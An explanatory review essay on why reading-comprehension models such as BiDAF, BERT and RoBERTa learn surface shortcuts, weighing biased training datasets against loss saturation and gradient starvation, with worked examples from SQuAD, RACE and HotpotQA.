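# Why reading-comprehension models learn shortcuts: biased training data or the way models are built and trained

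## The task, the shortcuts and the suspected causes

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a given passage. Researchers use it to test how well a computer system understands language, and since about 2016 they have had datasets of about a hundred thousand questions for training neural networks to do it. Many of those networks scored close to humans on the datasets' own test questions, and some scored higher. The same networks often fail when somebody rewords a question or adds an irrelevant sentence to the passage, which suggests that they reached many of their right answers through rules based on surface cues, which researchers call shortcuts. Researchers disagree about whether networks learn shortcuts because of the training questions or because of how the networks are designed and trained.

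*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates most of the problem with a small example. A question asks when the Scholastic journal came out, and the passage mentions a Scholastic magazine, begun as a one-page journal in September 1876. To answer as the task intends, a reader has to recognize that the journal, the magazine and the one-page journal are the same publication (coreference), and that "begun" here means the same as "come out" (paraphrase). But a system could also answer correctly without understanding what a journal is, by matching the word "when" to the only date in the passage.

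The first way of answering is the intended solution, which the dataset's makers meant to test. The second is a shortcut, a rule that uses partial evidence to answer many questions correctly without the reading skill being tested. A question is a shortcut question if a given shortcut answers it correctly, and an anti-shortcut question if that shortcut fails. Adding a second date to the passage, such as the year a rival paper closed, would turn the Scholastic question from a shortcut question into an anti-shortcut question, though a human reader would hardly notice the difference.

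### Formats, datasets and models

The Scholastic question is extractive, meaning the system has to answer by marking the start and end of a span, or stretch of words, in the passage. The best-known extractive dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write its 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The web page reminded workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting. One paragraph states that precipitation "falls under gravity". To answer the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", a reader has to work out that "under" indicates a cause here rather than a place.

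Extractive answers get two scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the correct one. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the system's answer that are also in the correct one) and recall (the share of words in the correct answer that the system gave). A system that answered only "1876" to the Scholastic question would have precision 1 and recall ½. Its F1 would be 2 × 1 × ½ ÷ (1 + ½) = ⅔, and its exact match score would be 0.

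In the multiple-choice format, the system picks one of several options, which need not appear in the passage. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. In one passage, a girl named Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she can't pay the postage. She later admits that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope. Pupils are asked why she handed the letter back. The correct option is that she already knew what it said, and one of the wrong options is that she had no money.

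Any count of "easy" questions depends on who labels them, because labellers evidently draw the line between word matching and paraphrase differently. Crowdworkers judged that 15.8% of a sample of RACE questions needed only word matching, against 39.8% for SQuAD in an earlier labelling by other researchers, which makes RACE look harder. But Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of their own SQuAD questions and found some difference in wording or syntax between the question and the answer sentence in every one.

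Multi-hop questions require the reader to combine facts from more than one document, such as one article that names a film's director and another that gives the director's birthplace. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built 113,000 of these questions from Wikipedia for *HotpotQA* and marked the sentences that support each answer. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes HotpotQA's distractor setting, in which the system receives ten articles, two with the supporting facts and eight meant to mislead it.

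The experiments repeatedly use three systems. One is BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016). It computes which passage words matter for each question word, and which question words matter for each passage word. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey, presents this two-way attention as a fix for earlier networks, whose one-way attention missed some of the links between question and passage. BiDAF starts with pretrained word vectors and learns everything else from the question-answer pairs.

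BERT, a transformer network that Google released in 2018, first learns by guessing hidden words in a large body of ordinary text (pretraining) and then trains on questions (fine-tuning). RoBERTa keeps BERT's network but changes the pretraining. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports that it pretrained for longer and on 160GB of text instead of 16GB. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) lists two further differences: RoBERTa's pretraining hides different words each time a sentence is used, and it leaves out a side task called next-sentence prediction. All three systems are small and old by the standards of 2026, but they matter because so much of the research on shortcuts relies on them.

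### Five shortcuts

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) defines five shortcuts precisely enough for a program to check whether each one works on a given question. Three of them apply to the extractive task.

Answer-type matching, the rule from the Scholastic example, uses the question word to determine what type of thing the answer must be, then picks the only thing of that type in the passage. Shinoda and colleagues count it as working only if the passage contains no other named entity of the answer's type. Lai and colleagues call the same rule question word matching.

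Word matching means choosing the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. For example, SQuAD contains the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", and its passage has the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." The two share six words in a row, and the answer, "Students", is one of the two words left over. Word matching finds only the sentence, so in practice it is combined with another cue that picks out the answer.

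The answer-position shortcut is cruder. If most of the training answers are in the first sentence, a network can learn to look only there. It would find "gravity" that way, since the phrase about precipitation comes from the first sentence of its paragraph.

In multiple-choice questions the cue may lie in the options alone. Some words occur in correct options more often than chance allows, and a network can learn to favour any option that contains one, whatever the passage says. To find such word-label correlations Shinoda and colleagues use a z-statistic:

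z = (p(y|w) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of options that contain the word w, p(y|w) is the share of those options that are correct, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is ¼ with four options. The formula printed in their paper omits the subtraction of p₀, which is needed to measure deviation from chance. A word that appears in 1,000 options, 300 of them correct, would score about 3.7. In RACE, "and" has the highest score, 23.6, while "above" and "may" both score 20.7. "Above" probably scores high because of options like "all of the above".

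The last shortcut is lexical overlap, which means choosing the option with the largest share of words that also occur in the passage or the question. In the question about Alice's letter, seven of the eight words in the wrong option "she had no money to pay the postage" occur in the passage, compared with seven of the ten in the correct option, "she had already known what was written in the letter". Because lexical overlap ranks the wrong option above the correct one, this is an anti-shortcut question for lexical overlap.

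Several of these shortcuts can work on the same question. If the sentence about September 1876 were the first in its passage, the type and position shortcuts would both lead to the date, and so would real reading. A right answer is therefore very weak evidence of how the system found it.

### Detecting a shortcut

A high score on an ordinary test set does not rule out a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small, fully connected network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but when the shapes moved to other positions it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than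 shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and no test on pictures from the same source can show which one the network learned. Researchers who suspect a shortcut therefore need a test in which the cue no longer predicts the answer, and in reading comprehension they have mostly used four such tests.

The simplest way to test for a shortcut is to split an existing test set into shortcut and anti-shortcut questions and compare the scores. Shinoda and colleagues do this with a fixed rule for each shortcut. But the two groups may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A passage with three dates offers more chances for error than a passage with one, so we would expect a gap in scores even from a system that follows the coreference but sometimes makes mistakes. Human scores on the same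 two groups would help show whether one is harder. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a similar control for a different property. Their early statistical model did worse as the syntax of the question and the answer sentence diverged, but humans did not.

Paired versions of the same question remove much of that problem. Lai and colleagues took questions from SQuAD and paraphrased text by machine-translating it from English through German and Chinese and back to English. In one of their two datasets, for example, a question asks when Luther graduated. The passage in the harder version gives 1501 as the year he entered university and 1506 as the year he received his master's degree. The easier version leaves out the sentence with 1501. In the other dataset, the harder version contains only a paraphrase of the answer sentence, while the easier version also contains the original sentence, so word matching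 works too.

They then checked 20 pairs from each dataset by hand, 80 questions in all, and found that 76 had an answer. Of the 36 answerable harder questions, 30 needed the paraphrase, and 36 of the 40 easier ones could be answered with the shortcut. That is decent for automatic construction, on a small sample, but about one in six of the harder questions tests something else. The two versions also still differ in difficulty, because deleting 1501 shortens the passage and removes a rival answer, which helps any reader. And a correct answer to the easier version could come from either the shortcut or the paraphrase, since the passage contains both.

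A partial-input test removes part of the input, trains or tests a model on the rest, and records how often it still answers correctly. Given the passage about the Scholastic and only the word "when", a model can still produce September 1876. Shinoda and colleagues cite work in which models that saw only the options beat chance on RACE. Such results show that the data allow a shortcut, but not that a model takes it when given the whole input, since a model that could answer from "when" alone may still use the rest of the question. Shinoda and colleagues also object that, in practice, the set of questions a partial-input model solves changes with the choice of model and random seed. The test also fails to detect word matching, which needs both question and passage, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the dataset has no shortcuts.

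The fourth method adds a sentence to the passage that looks like it answers the question but doesn't. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses a program to write these sentences. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program first swaps names for similar names and other words for their opposites, so ABC becomes NBC and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here Central Park, and combines it with the altered question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fix the grammar and discard sentences that conflict with the true answer, and the result is added to the end of the paragraph. For the Scholastic passage, the added sentence could give a different date for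 a different journal.

Adding a sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 across sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4 when the program tried up to five candidate sentences on each system and kept the most damaging one. With one candidate chosen at random, the best BiDAF system (an ensemble of several copies) still dropped from 80.0 to 46.9, while people dropped from 92.6 to 89.2. Jia and Liang found that the answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of the failures they analysed on four systems.

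This is strong evidence that the systems could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that shares its vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about which shortcut they used, because the added sentence imitates both the question's words and the answer's type. Passing the test would not prove much. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on data that included such sentences, its F1 on the adversarial questions rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph and changed the set of fake answers, and the retrained system scored 39.2. Apparently it had learned another shortcut, which was to ignore last sentences and certain names.

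The test is consistent with both explanations. The sixteen systems included a plain logistic regression, whose score also halved, so the problem is not specific to one network design. But all sixteen were trained on SQuAD, and all were adjusted during training to bring their output closer to the correct answer. The two Mnemonic Reader systems scored about 6 points higher than the others on the test. Jia and Liang suspect, but did not test, that a layer relating distant parts of the paragraph to each other helped.

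### What could be to blame

Shinoda and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, sort the causes of shortcut learning into two groups, dataset and model. Under dataset, they list studies which found that type matching, word matching or part of the input is enough to answer many questions. Under model, they oddly list remedies, which are training methods that make shortcuts less harmful, such as combining several models so that the main one unlearns the position cue. That a special training method suppresses a shortcut does not establish that the ordinary method produced it.

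"The model" is also too broad a category to treat as a single cause. Geirhos and colleagues name four components that together determine which solution a network learns: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. All except training data belong to the model side, and for reading comprehension it helps to add size and pretraining as separate factors.

Architecture here means only the network's structure, meaning its layers, its attention, the way it encodes word positions, and its output layer. Size is the number of adjustable parameters, which can grow while the structure stays the same. Pretraining sets the initial values of those parameters before the model is trained on any comprehension questions. It is hard to classify as a cause because it also involves learning from data, though not from the questions suspected of bias. Comparing BERT and RoBERTa helps isolate the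 effect of pretraining because they share an architecture.

The training objective, or loss function, is the quantity that training minimises. For extractive answers it is usually cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct start or end of the span. If the network already gives September 1876 a probability of 0.99 by using the "when" rule, the loss there is about 0.01, and further training on that question changes the network very little. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the parameters to reduce the loss, nearly always some form of gradient descent. Geirhos and colleagues cite results that the optimiser favours simple functions, and that the size of its steps affects which patterns a network learns.

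A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues use the term more broadly and count the training data as part of it. The narrower sense is more useful in the dispute about shortcuts because it separates the effect of the data from the effect of how models are built and trained.

### The causal question

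To identify the cause of a shortcut, we need to know which change would have prevented it with everything else held fixed. A training run combines six ingredients (training questions, architecture, size, pretraining, objective and optimiser) to produce a model with some gap between its scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions. Researchers can replace one ingredient, keep the other five, train again and measure the gap on the same test questions. Because the questions are the same, a built-in difference in difficulty affects both runs and can't by itself explain a change in the gap. A smaller gap counts as an improvement only if scores on the anti-shortcut questions rise, because a model can also narrow the gap without reading any better, by doing worse on the shortcut questions.

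It is difficult to change one suspected cause while holding the rest fixed. BERT differs from BiDAF in architecture, size and pretraining, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to any one of the three. Removing the shortcut questions from a training set makes it smaller and may change its mix of topics and kinds of answer. The question pairs that Lai and colleagues built are useful mainly because they can replace a question with the other one in its pair and leave the dataset's size and subject matter nearly unchanged.

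A shortcut may also have more than one cause. In the problem of stars and moons, scattering the shapes at random over the training pictures would have kept the network from relying on location. Geirhos and colleagues also note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken that shortcut even with the original pictures. So the data and the architecture both caused that shortcut, and an experiment showing that one was a cause would not have ruled out the other.

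## The case that the training data is the cause

According to the argument that blames the data, many training questions contain a surface cue that gives the answer away. Training lowers a network's average error over those questions, so it rewards any rule that answers many of them correctly, whether or not the rule involves reading. The network therefore learns the rule, and on this view a dataset on which the rule failed would have prevented that. Lai and colleagues argue that models rely on shortcuts because shortcuts can answer such a high proportion of their training questions.

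Most of the evidence supports the claim that shortcut questions are common. It dates mainly from 2017 to 2020, when researchers trained a network on one dataset at a time, and the largest network in these studies was BERT-large. The scores describe the models of that time, but the findings about the questions are less dated, because a question that an old network could answer without the passage, other than by luck, still doesn't need the passage.

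### How many questions a shortcut can answer

SQuAD contains the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that building went on in many palaces and churches, then lists two palaces and the church with years in brackets after each. A reader is supposed to connect the list to the sentence before it, but picking the date next to the church's name also gives the right answer. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) builds a small network around that rule. The network scores every stretch of up to ten words in the passage on how well it fits the type of answer the question calls for and on how many of the question's words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side, then adds the two scores. It mostly ignores word order.

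A model that relied on type matching and word matching reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD, when the best systems scored about 78. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN articles, it reached 37.6. These two methods are evidently enough for a large part of SQuAD and a smaller part of NewsQA.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, sorted the questions in twelve datasets into easy and hard. They called a question easy if a network scored above zero after seeing only its first two words, or if the answer lay in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD's questions were hard by this standard, and the BiDAF model's F1 score was 45.2 on those, compared with 77.2 overall. The share of hard questions ranged from 12.5% in MS MARCO, which consists of search-engine queries, to 66.4% in the harder part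 of ARC, a set of science exam questions.

The drop in scores on hard questions is partly an artefact of how the questions were sorted. On MCTest, a multiple-choice dataset about children's stories, the network got 4.3% of the hard questions right, when guessing would have given 25%. Lack of skill can't explain a score that far below chance. The sorting removed the questions that the network happened to get right from two words, so the remaining questions were mostly ones it had got wrong.

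Word matching is also not enough for every easy question. The researchers read 30 easy and 30 hard SQuAD questions and set aside those with an unclear answer or only one candidate answer. Seven of the easy questions had only one candidate, like the Scholastic question with its one date. Of the questions that remained, 13 of 22 easy ones needed only word matching, compared with 5 of 23 hard ones.

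The simplest rules hardly work on some datasets, such as the exam questions in RACE. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) reports that a rule choosing the option whose words were closest in meaning to the passage got 27.3% of 800 RACE questions right, barely better than guessing.

Many of HotpotQA's multi-hop questions need only one article. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. The article on the reserve mentions bonobos, and the article on bonobos gives the old name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, so a system can answer without the article on the reserve. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested this with a BERT model that read each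 of the ten paragraphs separately and could not combine them. Its F1 was 67.1, less than three points below the best system they list.

People could also often answer these two-article questions from one article. On 200 such questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two that were supposed to be necessary. The researchers then examined 100 questions to see why one article was so often enough. They judged that 27 needed both articles. Another 35 could be answered from one because the irrelevant paragraphs were poor decoys, and 26 because part of the question was redundant. Eight had never needed two articles, and four had faulty answers.

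### Answering with part of the input

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained networks on data in which either the question or the passage carried no information. They gave each passage a random question to train on passages alone, and replaced each passage with gibberish containing the candidate answers to train on questions alone. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the twenty-first. When the missing word was a verb, one network got 55.7% right from the twenty-first sentence alone and 52.5% with the story included. In Who-did-What, where the task is to supply a name missing from a news report, a stronger network scored 52.2% without seeing the question and 67.0% with it.

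SQuAD did much better on this test. The F1 of Kaushik and Lipton's network fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question, and they praised the dataset as unusually well designed. This doesn't contradict Weissenborn and colleagues, because a partial-input test can't detect word matching.

More precise tests are needed to separate word matching from reading. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) trained BERT-large on ten datasets and tested it on inputs stripped of the information a particular skill depends on. In one test they replaced every word of the passage and question with a code giving its part of speech and a number, using the same code wherever the word recurred. The codes showed which question words also occurred in the passage, but not what those words were. Trained and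 tested on these codes, BERT still scored 61.2 on SQuAD, against 91.5 on the normal text. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, it scored 62.1.

BERT scored 15.2 on SQuAD when each question was reduced to its question word, such as "when" or "who", only slightly more than the 12.0 it scored with no question. The shortcut in the Scholastic example therefore seems to account for few SQuAD answers by itself. But BERT had trained on whole questions, and a model can fail on a fragment just because it has never seen one. Similarly, shuffling all the words of the passage cut BERT's F1 to 35.9, but it reached 68.0 after training on shuffled passages.

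On RACE, BERT chose the correct option 68.8% of the time when given the passage, question and four options, 41.0% without the passage, and 34.9% with only the options. The researchers also took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and shuffled the words of each passage. People could then find grounds for an answer to 30% of the questions, whereas BERT still answered 75% correctly. With so few questions the exact figures mean little, but the gap suggests that BERT was using regularities in the options that people don't notice.

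Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT-base on five extractive datasets. On Natural Questions, which Google built from real searches, the model scored 73.5 F1 with the full question and 50.3 with only its first word. A program that returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on scored 35.9. These scores are probably slightly inflated, since some questions have no answer in the passage and a system gets full marks for declining to answer them.

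Sen and Saffari's test with wrong answers is harder to interpret. They replaced the answers to 90% of SQuAD's answerable training questions with random text from the passage, and BERT still scored 32.1 F1 on answerable test questions, down from 78.5. They conclude that a model can answer parts of the test set without learning comprehension from correct examples. But the training data still contained thousands of correct answers, and a model can't learn a consistent wrong rule from random errors, so a pretrained network might retain some of its score on any dataset.

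### How the cues get in

Someone who writes a question with the passage in view tends to reuse its words, and SQuAD's instructions to avoid this evidently didn't prevent it. The 2018 figures from Sugawara and colleagues make it possible to compare datasets by what the question writers could see:

| Dataset | What the writers saw | Sentences per passage | Answer in the sentence most like the question |
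|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage | 5.2 | 76.3% |
| NarrativeQA | The passage (a plot summary) | 27.6 | 52.6% |
| NewsQA | A headline and summary | 30.3 | 46.3% |
| TriviaQA | No passage (quiz questions) | 28.5 | 20.5% |
| MS MARCO | No passage (search queries) | 31.5 | 18.6% |

SQuAD's figure is not comparable with the others, because a sentence picked at random from a five-sentence passage would contain the answer about a fifth of the time. The other four datasets have passages of similar length, and their share falls from about half to about a fifth as the writers see less of the text. These datasets also differ in subject and type of answer, so the pattern is only suggestive.

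A dataset can contain shortcuts even when the question writers haven't seen the passages. The people whose searches became Natural Questions hadn't, but the first word of a question was often enough to find the answer. The passages that Sen and Saffari used average only 96 words, and a passage that short is unlikely to contain many dates or people that could answer a "when" or "who" question. HotpotQA's weakness came from its irrelevant paragraphs, which its makers selected for sharing words with the question rather than for containing rival answers of the right type.

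Crowdsourcing instructions are another source of bias. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) note in *Competency Problems* that such instructions prime workers to use particular language, and trace common patterns in two comprehension datasets, DROP and ROPES, to what the annotators were told. If the guidelines' example of a good question begins "How many more", many workers will write questions that begin that way.

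### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues turned the complaint about cues into a general principle. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the correct label. If there are two labels, each should be correct for half of the inputs that contain any given word. They give the example of "amazing" in film reviews, which usually goes with praise. A competent reader knows that the word can also occur in a sarcastic review or after "not", and so judges the whole sentence. They consider every correlation between a single word and a label spurious in a language-understanding task, because meaning comes from how words combine.

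Gardner and colleagues then model how people introduce bias into a balanced dataset. Suppose the writers draw from a balanced supply of examples, but whenever "amazing" appears in a negative review, they discard it with probability r and draw another. Take 200 reviews containing the word, 100 positive and 100 negative, and let r be 0.2. The writers keep all 100 positive reviews and, on average, 80 of the negative ones, so the positive share is 100/180, or about 0.556. In general it is 1/(2 − r). Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles what human bias does to datasets, not that anyone writes questions this way.

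To detect the bias, they use the z-statistic that Shinoda and colleagues later applied to the options in RACE. With two labels, p₀ is ½, so the numerator is 0.556 − 0.5 and the denominator is 0.5/√n. If "amazing" occurs in 100 reviews, z is 0.056/0.05, or about 1.1, which could easily be chance. If it occurs in 10,000, z is 0.056/0.005, or about 11. Testing every word in a large vocabulary requires a strict threshold (about 5 for the 28,000 words in one of their datasets), so the test would miss this slight bias in the small collection but clearly detect it in the large one. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias, because the share stays at 0.556 however large n becomes.

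They applied the test to SNLI, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words exceeded the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". Multiple-choice comprehension has the same problem. In ReClor, one of the datasets that Shinoda and colleagues analysed, the word most strongly associated with correct options is "a", with a z of 6.7.

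This strengthens the data explanation in one respect, because it implies that any large dataset written by people will contain usable cues, however careful its makers are. It also makes the proposed cure look harder. The principle fits extractive questions less well, because it assumes a fixed set of labels. In extractive questions, the "label" is a place in the passage, and the features that matter most are relations between question and passage rather than single words.

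### From an available cue to a learned one

Neither a cue's presence in the data nor the partial-input results show that a model uses the cue. Sugawara and colleagues conclude from those results only that many questions don't require the skills they tested.

Minimising average error doesn't by itself explain why a network settles for a shortcut that sometimes fails. Suppose a shortcut answers 90 of 100 training questions correctly. A network that always uses it makes ten errors, and a network that reads properly makes none, so minimising the average error favours reading. The data determine how much a network gains by going beyond the shortcut. Here it gains ten correct answers, and it would gain nothing only if the shortcut answered all 100. To explain why the network stops at 90, we have to add something about the learner, for example that it finds the shortcut sooner or that the pressure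 to improve fades once most answers are right.

Some evidence does concern what models use. Weissenborn and colleagues examined the answers of FastQA, a larger network they had built, which scored about 76 on SQuAD. Their rule of matching type and nearby words would have produced 44 of the 50 correct answers they examined, but reading would have produced those too. The mistakes are more informative, and the rule accounts for 35 of the 55 they examined. Asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA took its answer from the words "Tibetan Buddhism", but the correct answer was Taoism. However, Weissenborn and colleagues had given FastQA an input marking which passage words occur in the question, so its reliance on those words is not very surprising.

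Sen and Saffari found something similar in BERT, which had no such input. Models trained on the five datasets were more likely to answer correctly when the question shared many words with the passage. When a question had no answer, high overlap made them more likely to give one anyway. Models can also ignore the passage. *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (2021) reports that GenBERT, a model for questions involving numbers, kept more than 56% of its predictions when the researchers swapped the passage for a random one from the same collection.

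Gardner and colleagues tested whether models had learned the correlations in SNLI by giving a network a single word as its entire input. Words with a high z raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z. On a smaller dataset of the same kind, the difference was 2 points. The network had therefore learned the correlations, but because it had nothing else to use, the test doesn't show how much weight those words carry in a full sentence.

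### Whether better data can be had

Min and colleagues tried to repair HotpotQA. They replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones that their single-paragraph model wrongly chose as the source of the answer, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. When they made the same change to the training set and retrained the model, its F1 recovered to 60.1. It still recovered to 58.4 when the new paragraphs had to be about the same type of thing as the real ones. The model still couldn't combine two paragraphs, so the repaired questions must have contained other cues that it could learn. Who-did-What's makers also removed questions to defeat simple strategies such as choosing the most frequent name, but Kaushik and Lipton's network still got more than half the answers right without being given the question.

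Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing a dataset can't solve the problem of shortcuts, because too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal. Consider four very short reviews: "good" and "not bad" are positive, and "bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but the pair "not good" still does. We could balance pairs too, by adding examples in which "not good" is part of something positive, then three-word phrases, and so on. But if we balanced every combination, nothing in the text would predict the label, and a model would have nothing to learn.

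Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether balancing is desirable. Gardner and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a system meant only to classify film reviews accurately should use "amazing" as a cue. They want the word's correlation with positive reviews removed when the aim is to build or test a system that understands how language expresses opinion. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the data are for. The objection is strongest for training sets, because removing a cue from them may take away something true about how people write, whereas removing it from a test set doesn't affect what a model learns.

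Those who defend better data can reply that a dataset may contain correlations, as long as the cues that networks actually pick up fail often enough that a model does better by reading the passage. Gardner and colleagues propose using their statistic to monitor bias while a dataset is being built, and recommend small edits to existing examples as one remedy. Sugawara and colleagues also want question writers to check for shortcuts as they write, because deleting easy questions afterwards may create new biases.

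Dataset design does seem to matter. When Sugawara and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's words with codes, BERT scored 56.4 on the relevant paragraphs alone but only 16.8 with the irrelevant ones included. More text makes any task harder, but BERT's score on ordinary words dropped only from 76.3 to 63.6, so the extra paragraphs hurt matching far more than they hurt whatever BERT does with ordinary words. BiDAF, which has no pretraining beyond its word vectors, learned to handle many paraphrases when Lai and colleagues trained it on questions without the shortcut.

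## The case that the loss function and gradient descent are the cause

A training set full of shortcuts usually allows the intended solution too. A network can answer the St. Kazimierz Church question correctly by reading the passage or by just picking the date next to the church's name, so the data doesn't determine which method it learns. Those who blame training argue that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss favours the shortcut, because the network learns it first and, once it produces confident right answers, training does little to make the network learn anything else.

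Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, make this argument about reading comprehension. One SQuAD question asks which Bond producer refused to confirm that a script had changed to please the Mexican authorities. The passage describes this rumour and says that the producer Michael G. Wilson denied it. Understanding why Wilson is the answer requires working out what he denied and recognising that denying something is a way of not confirming it. But Wilson is the only producer in the passage, so a model can find him from the word "producer" and ignore the rest of the question. Lewis and Fan argue that the loss then saturates, which means the question stops contributing to training because the model is already confident of the answer. They say this is part of the reason models overfit to biases.

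### How the training signal fades

The effect is easiest to calculate for a choice between two answers. The margin m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−m)), which is the −log p of the extractive task with p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m), which has size 1 − p. Gradient descent changes the weight on a cue in proportion to that size multiplied by how strongly the cue is present in the question. The size is 0.5 when m is 0 and the model is guessing, and about 0.0474 when m is 3 and the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.95. An extractive model has many more candidate answers, but the slope of its loss with respect to the right answer's score still has size 1 − p.

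Suppose the intended cue is present in every question in a batch of 100. Before training, each question contributes 0.5 to the gradient towards using that cue, for a total of 50. If the model then learns a shortcut that brings 90 of the questions to a margin of 3 and leaves the other 10 at 0, the 90 contribute 90 × 0.0474, or about 4.3, and the 10 still contribute 5. The total falls to about 9.3. If the shortcut worked on only 10 of the questions, the total would fall only to about 45.5.

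These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real network. The calculation assumes that the intended cue is equally strong in every question, that the model hasn't yet given it any weight, and that the shortcut favors no answer in the 10 questions it can't answer. If the shortcut strongly favored a wrong answer in those questions, their margin would be −3 and the total pull would be about 13.8.

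The total pull, 100 × (0.0474s + 0.5(1 − s)), also depends on s, the share of shortcut questions. It falls sharply only if the loss flattens out on confident answers and most of the questions are shortcut questions. Loss saturation is therefore compatible with the argument about data, although the two are often presented as rival explanations.

Saturation also can't explain everything by itself. The pull towards the intended cue weakens but doesn't disappear, and after the collapse more than half of it comes from the 10 questions that the shortcut can't answer. Given enough time, those questions should teach the model to read, unless it finds another way to get them right. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, think that what usually happens instead is that the loss flattens on the majority of examples, where the shortcut works, and the model then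 overfits to the minority, which amounts to memorising them.

A more serious objection is that nothing in the formula favours the shortcut. If the model had learned to recognise paraphrases first, its confidence would have weakened the gradient towards the "when" rule by the same amount. The effect also isn't specific to cross-entropy, since any loss that reaches its minimum when the answer is right will stop changing the model at that point. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why networks learn the shortcut first.

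### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way a frequent feature slows the learning of a less frequent one. In the paper's simplified case, one feature occurs in every example of a class and a second in only some. The network learns the second more slowly because the first has already lowered the loss on the examples that contain both.

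Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define the term more generally, using the strength of a feature. A feature is strong if many training examples share it and the untrained network's output is sensitive to it. If s_i is the strength of feature i, and z_j* is how much the fully trained network responds to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

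Pezeshki and colleagues prove that if two features are coupled, meaning that they overlap in the examples they help to classify, making the stronger one even stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes, two features, and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters.

In their simplest demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow gap that allowed a straight line to separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal position. The curved boundary did not return when they trained for longer,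 changed the optimiser or the architecture, or added several standard regularisers.

It did come back when they changed the objective. Their method, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the square of the network's output, which raises the loss for very confident answers. The shortcut in this toy problem therefore has two causes, much like the one in the problem of stars and moons, because a small change to the data produced it and changing only the objective removed it.

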